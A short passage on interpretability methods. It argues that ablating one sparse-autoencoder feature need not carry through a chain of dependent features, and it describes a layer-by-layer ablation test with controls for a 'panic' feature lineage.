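The same can happen in a lineage. Suppose removing feature 4102 lowers feature 11730 from 9 to 5, and removing feature 11730 switches off feature 880 at layer 7. If feature 880 only needs feature 11730 to stay above 4, removing 4102 won't affect it. Mueller argues that we can assume effects carry along a chain when all the information has to pass through each intermediate step, and sees no reason to expect this of individual SAE features.

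A claim about the whole panic lineage therefore needs its own test. The researcher removes feature 4102 at layer 5, runs the model to layer 11 and measures the lineage's feature at each layer along the way, with the same controls. The effect may shrink with distance, because each additional layer can compensate for the removal. Comparing it with the effects of the control ablations at each layer shows whether it shrinks faster or more slowly than usual.
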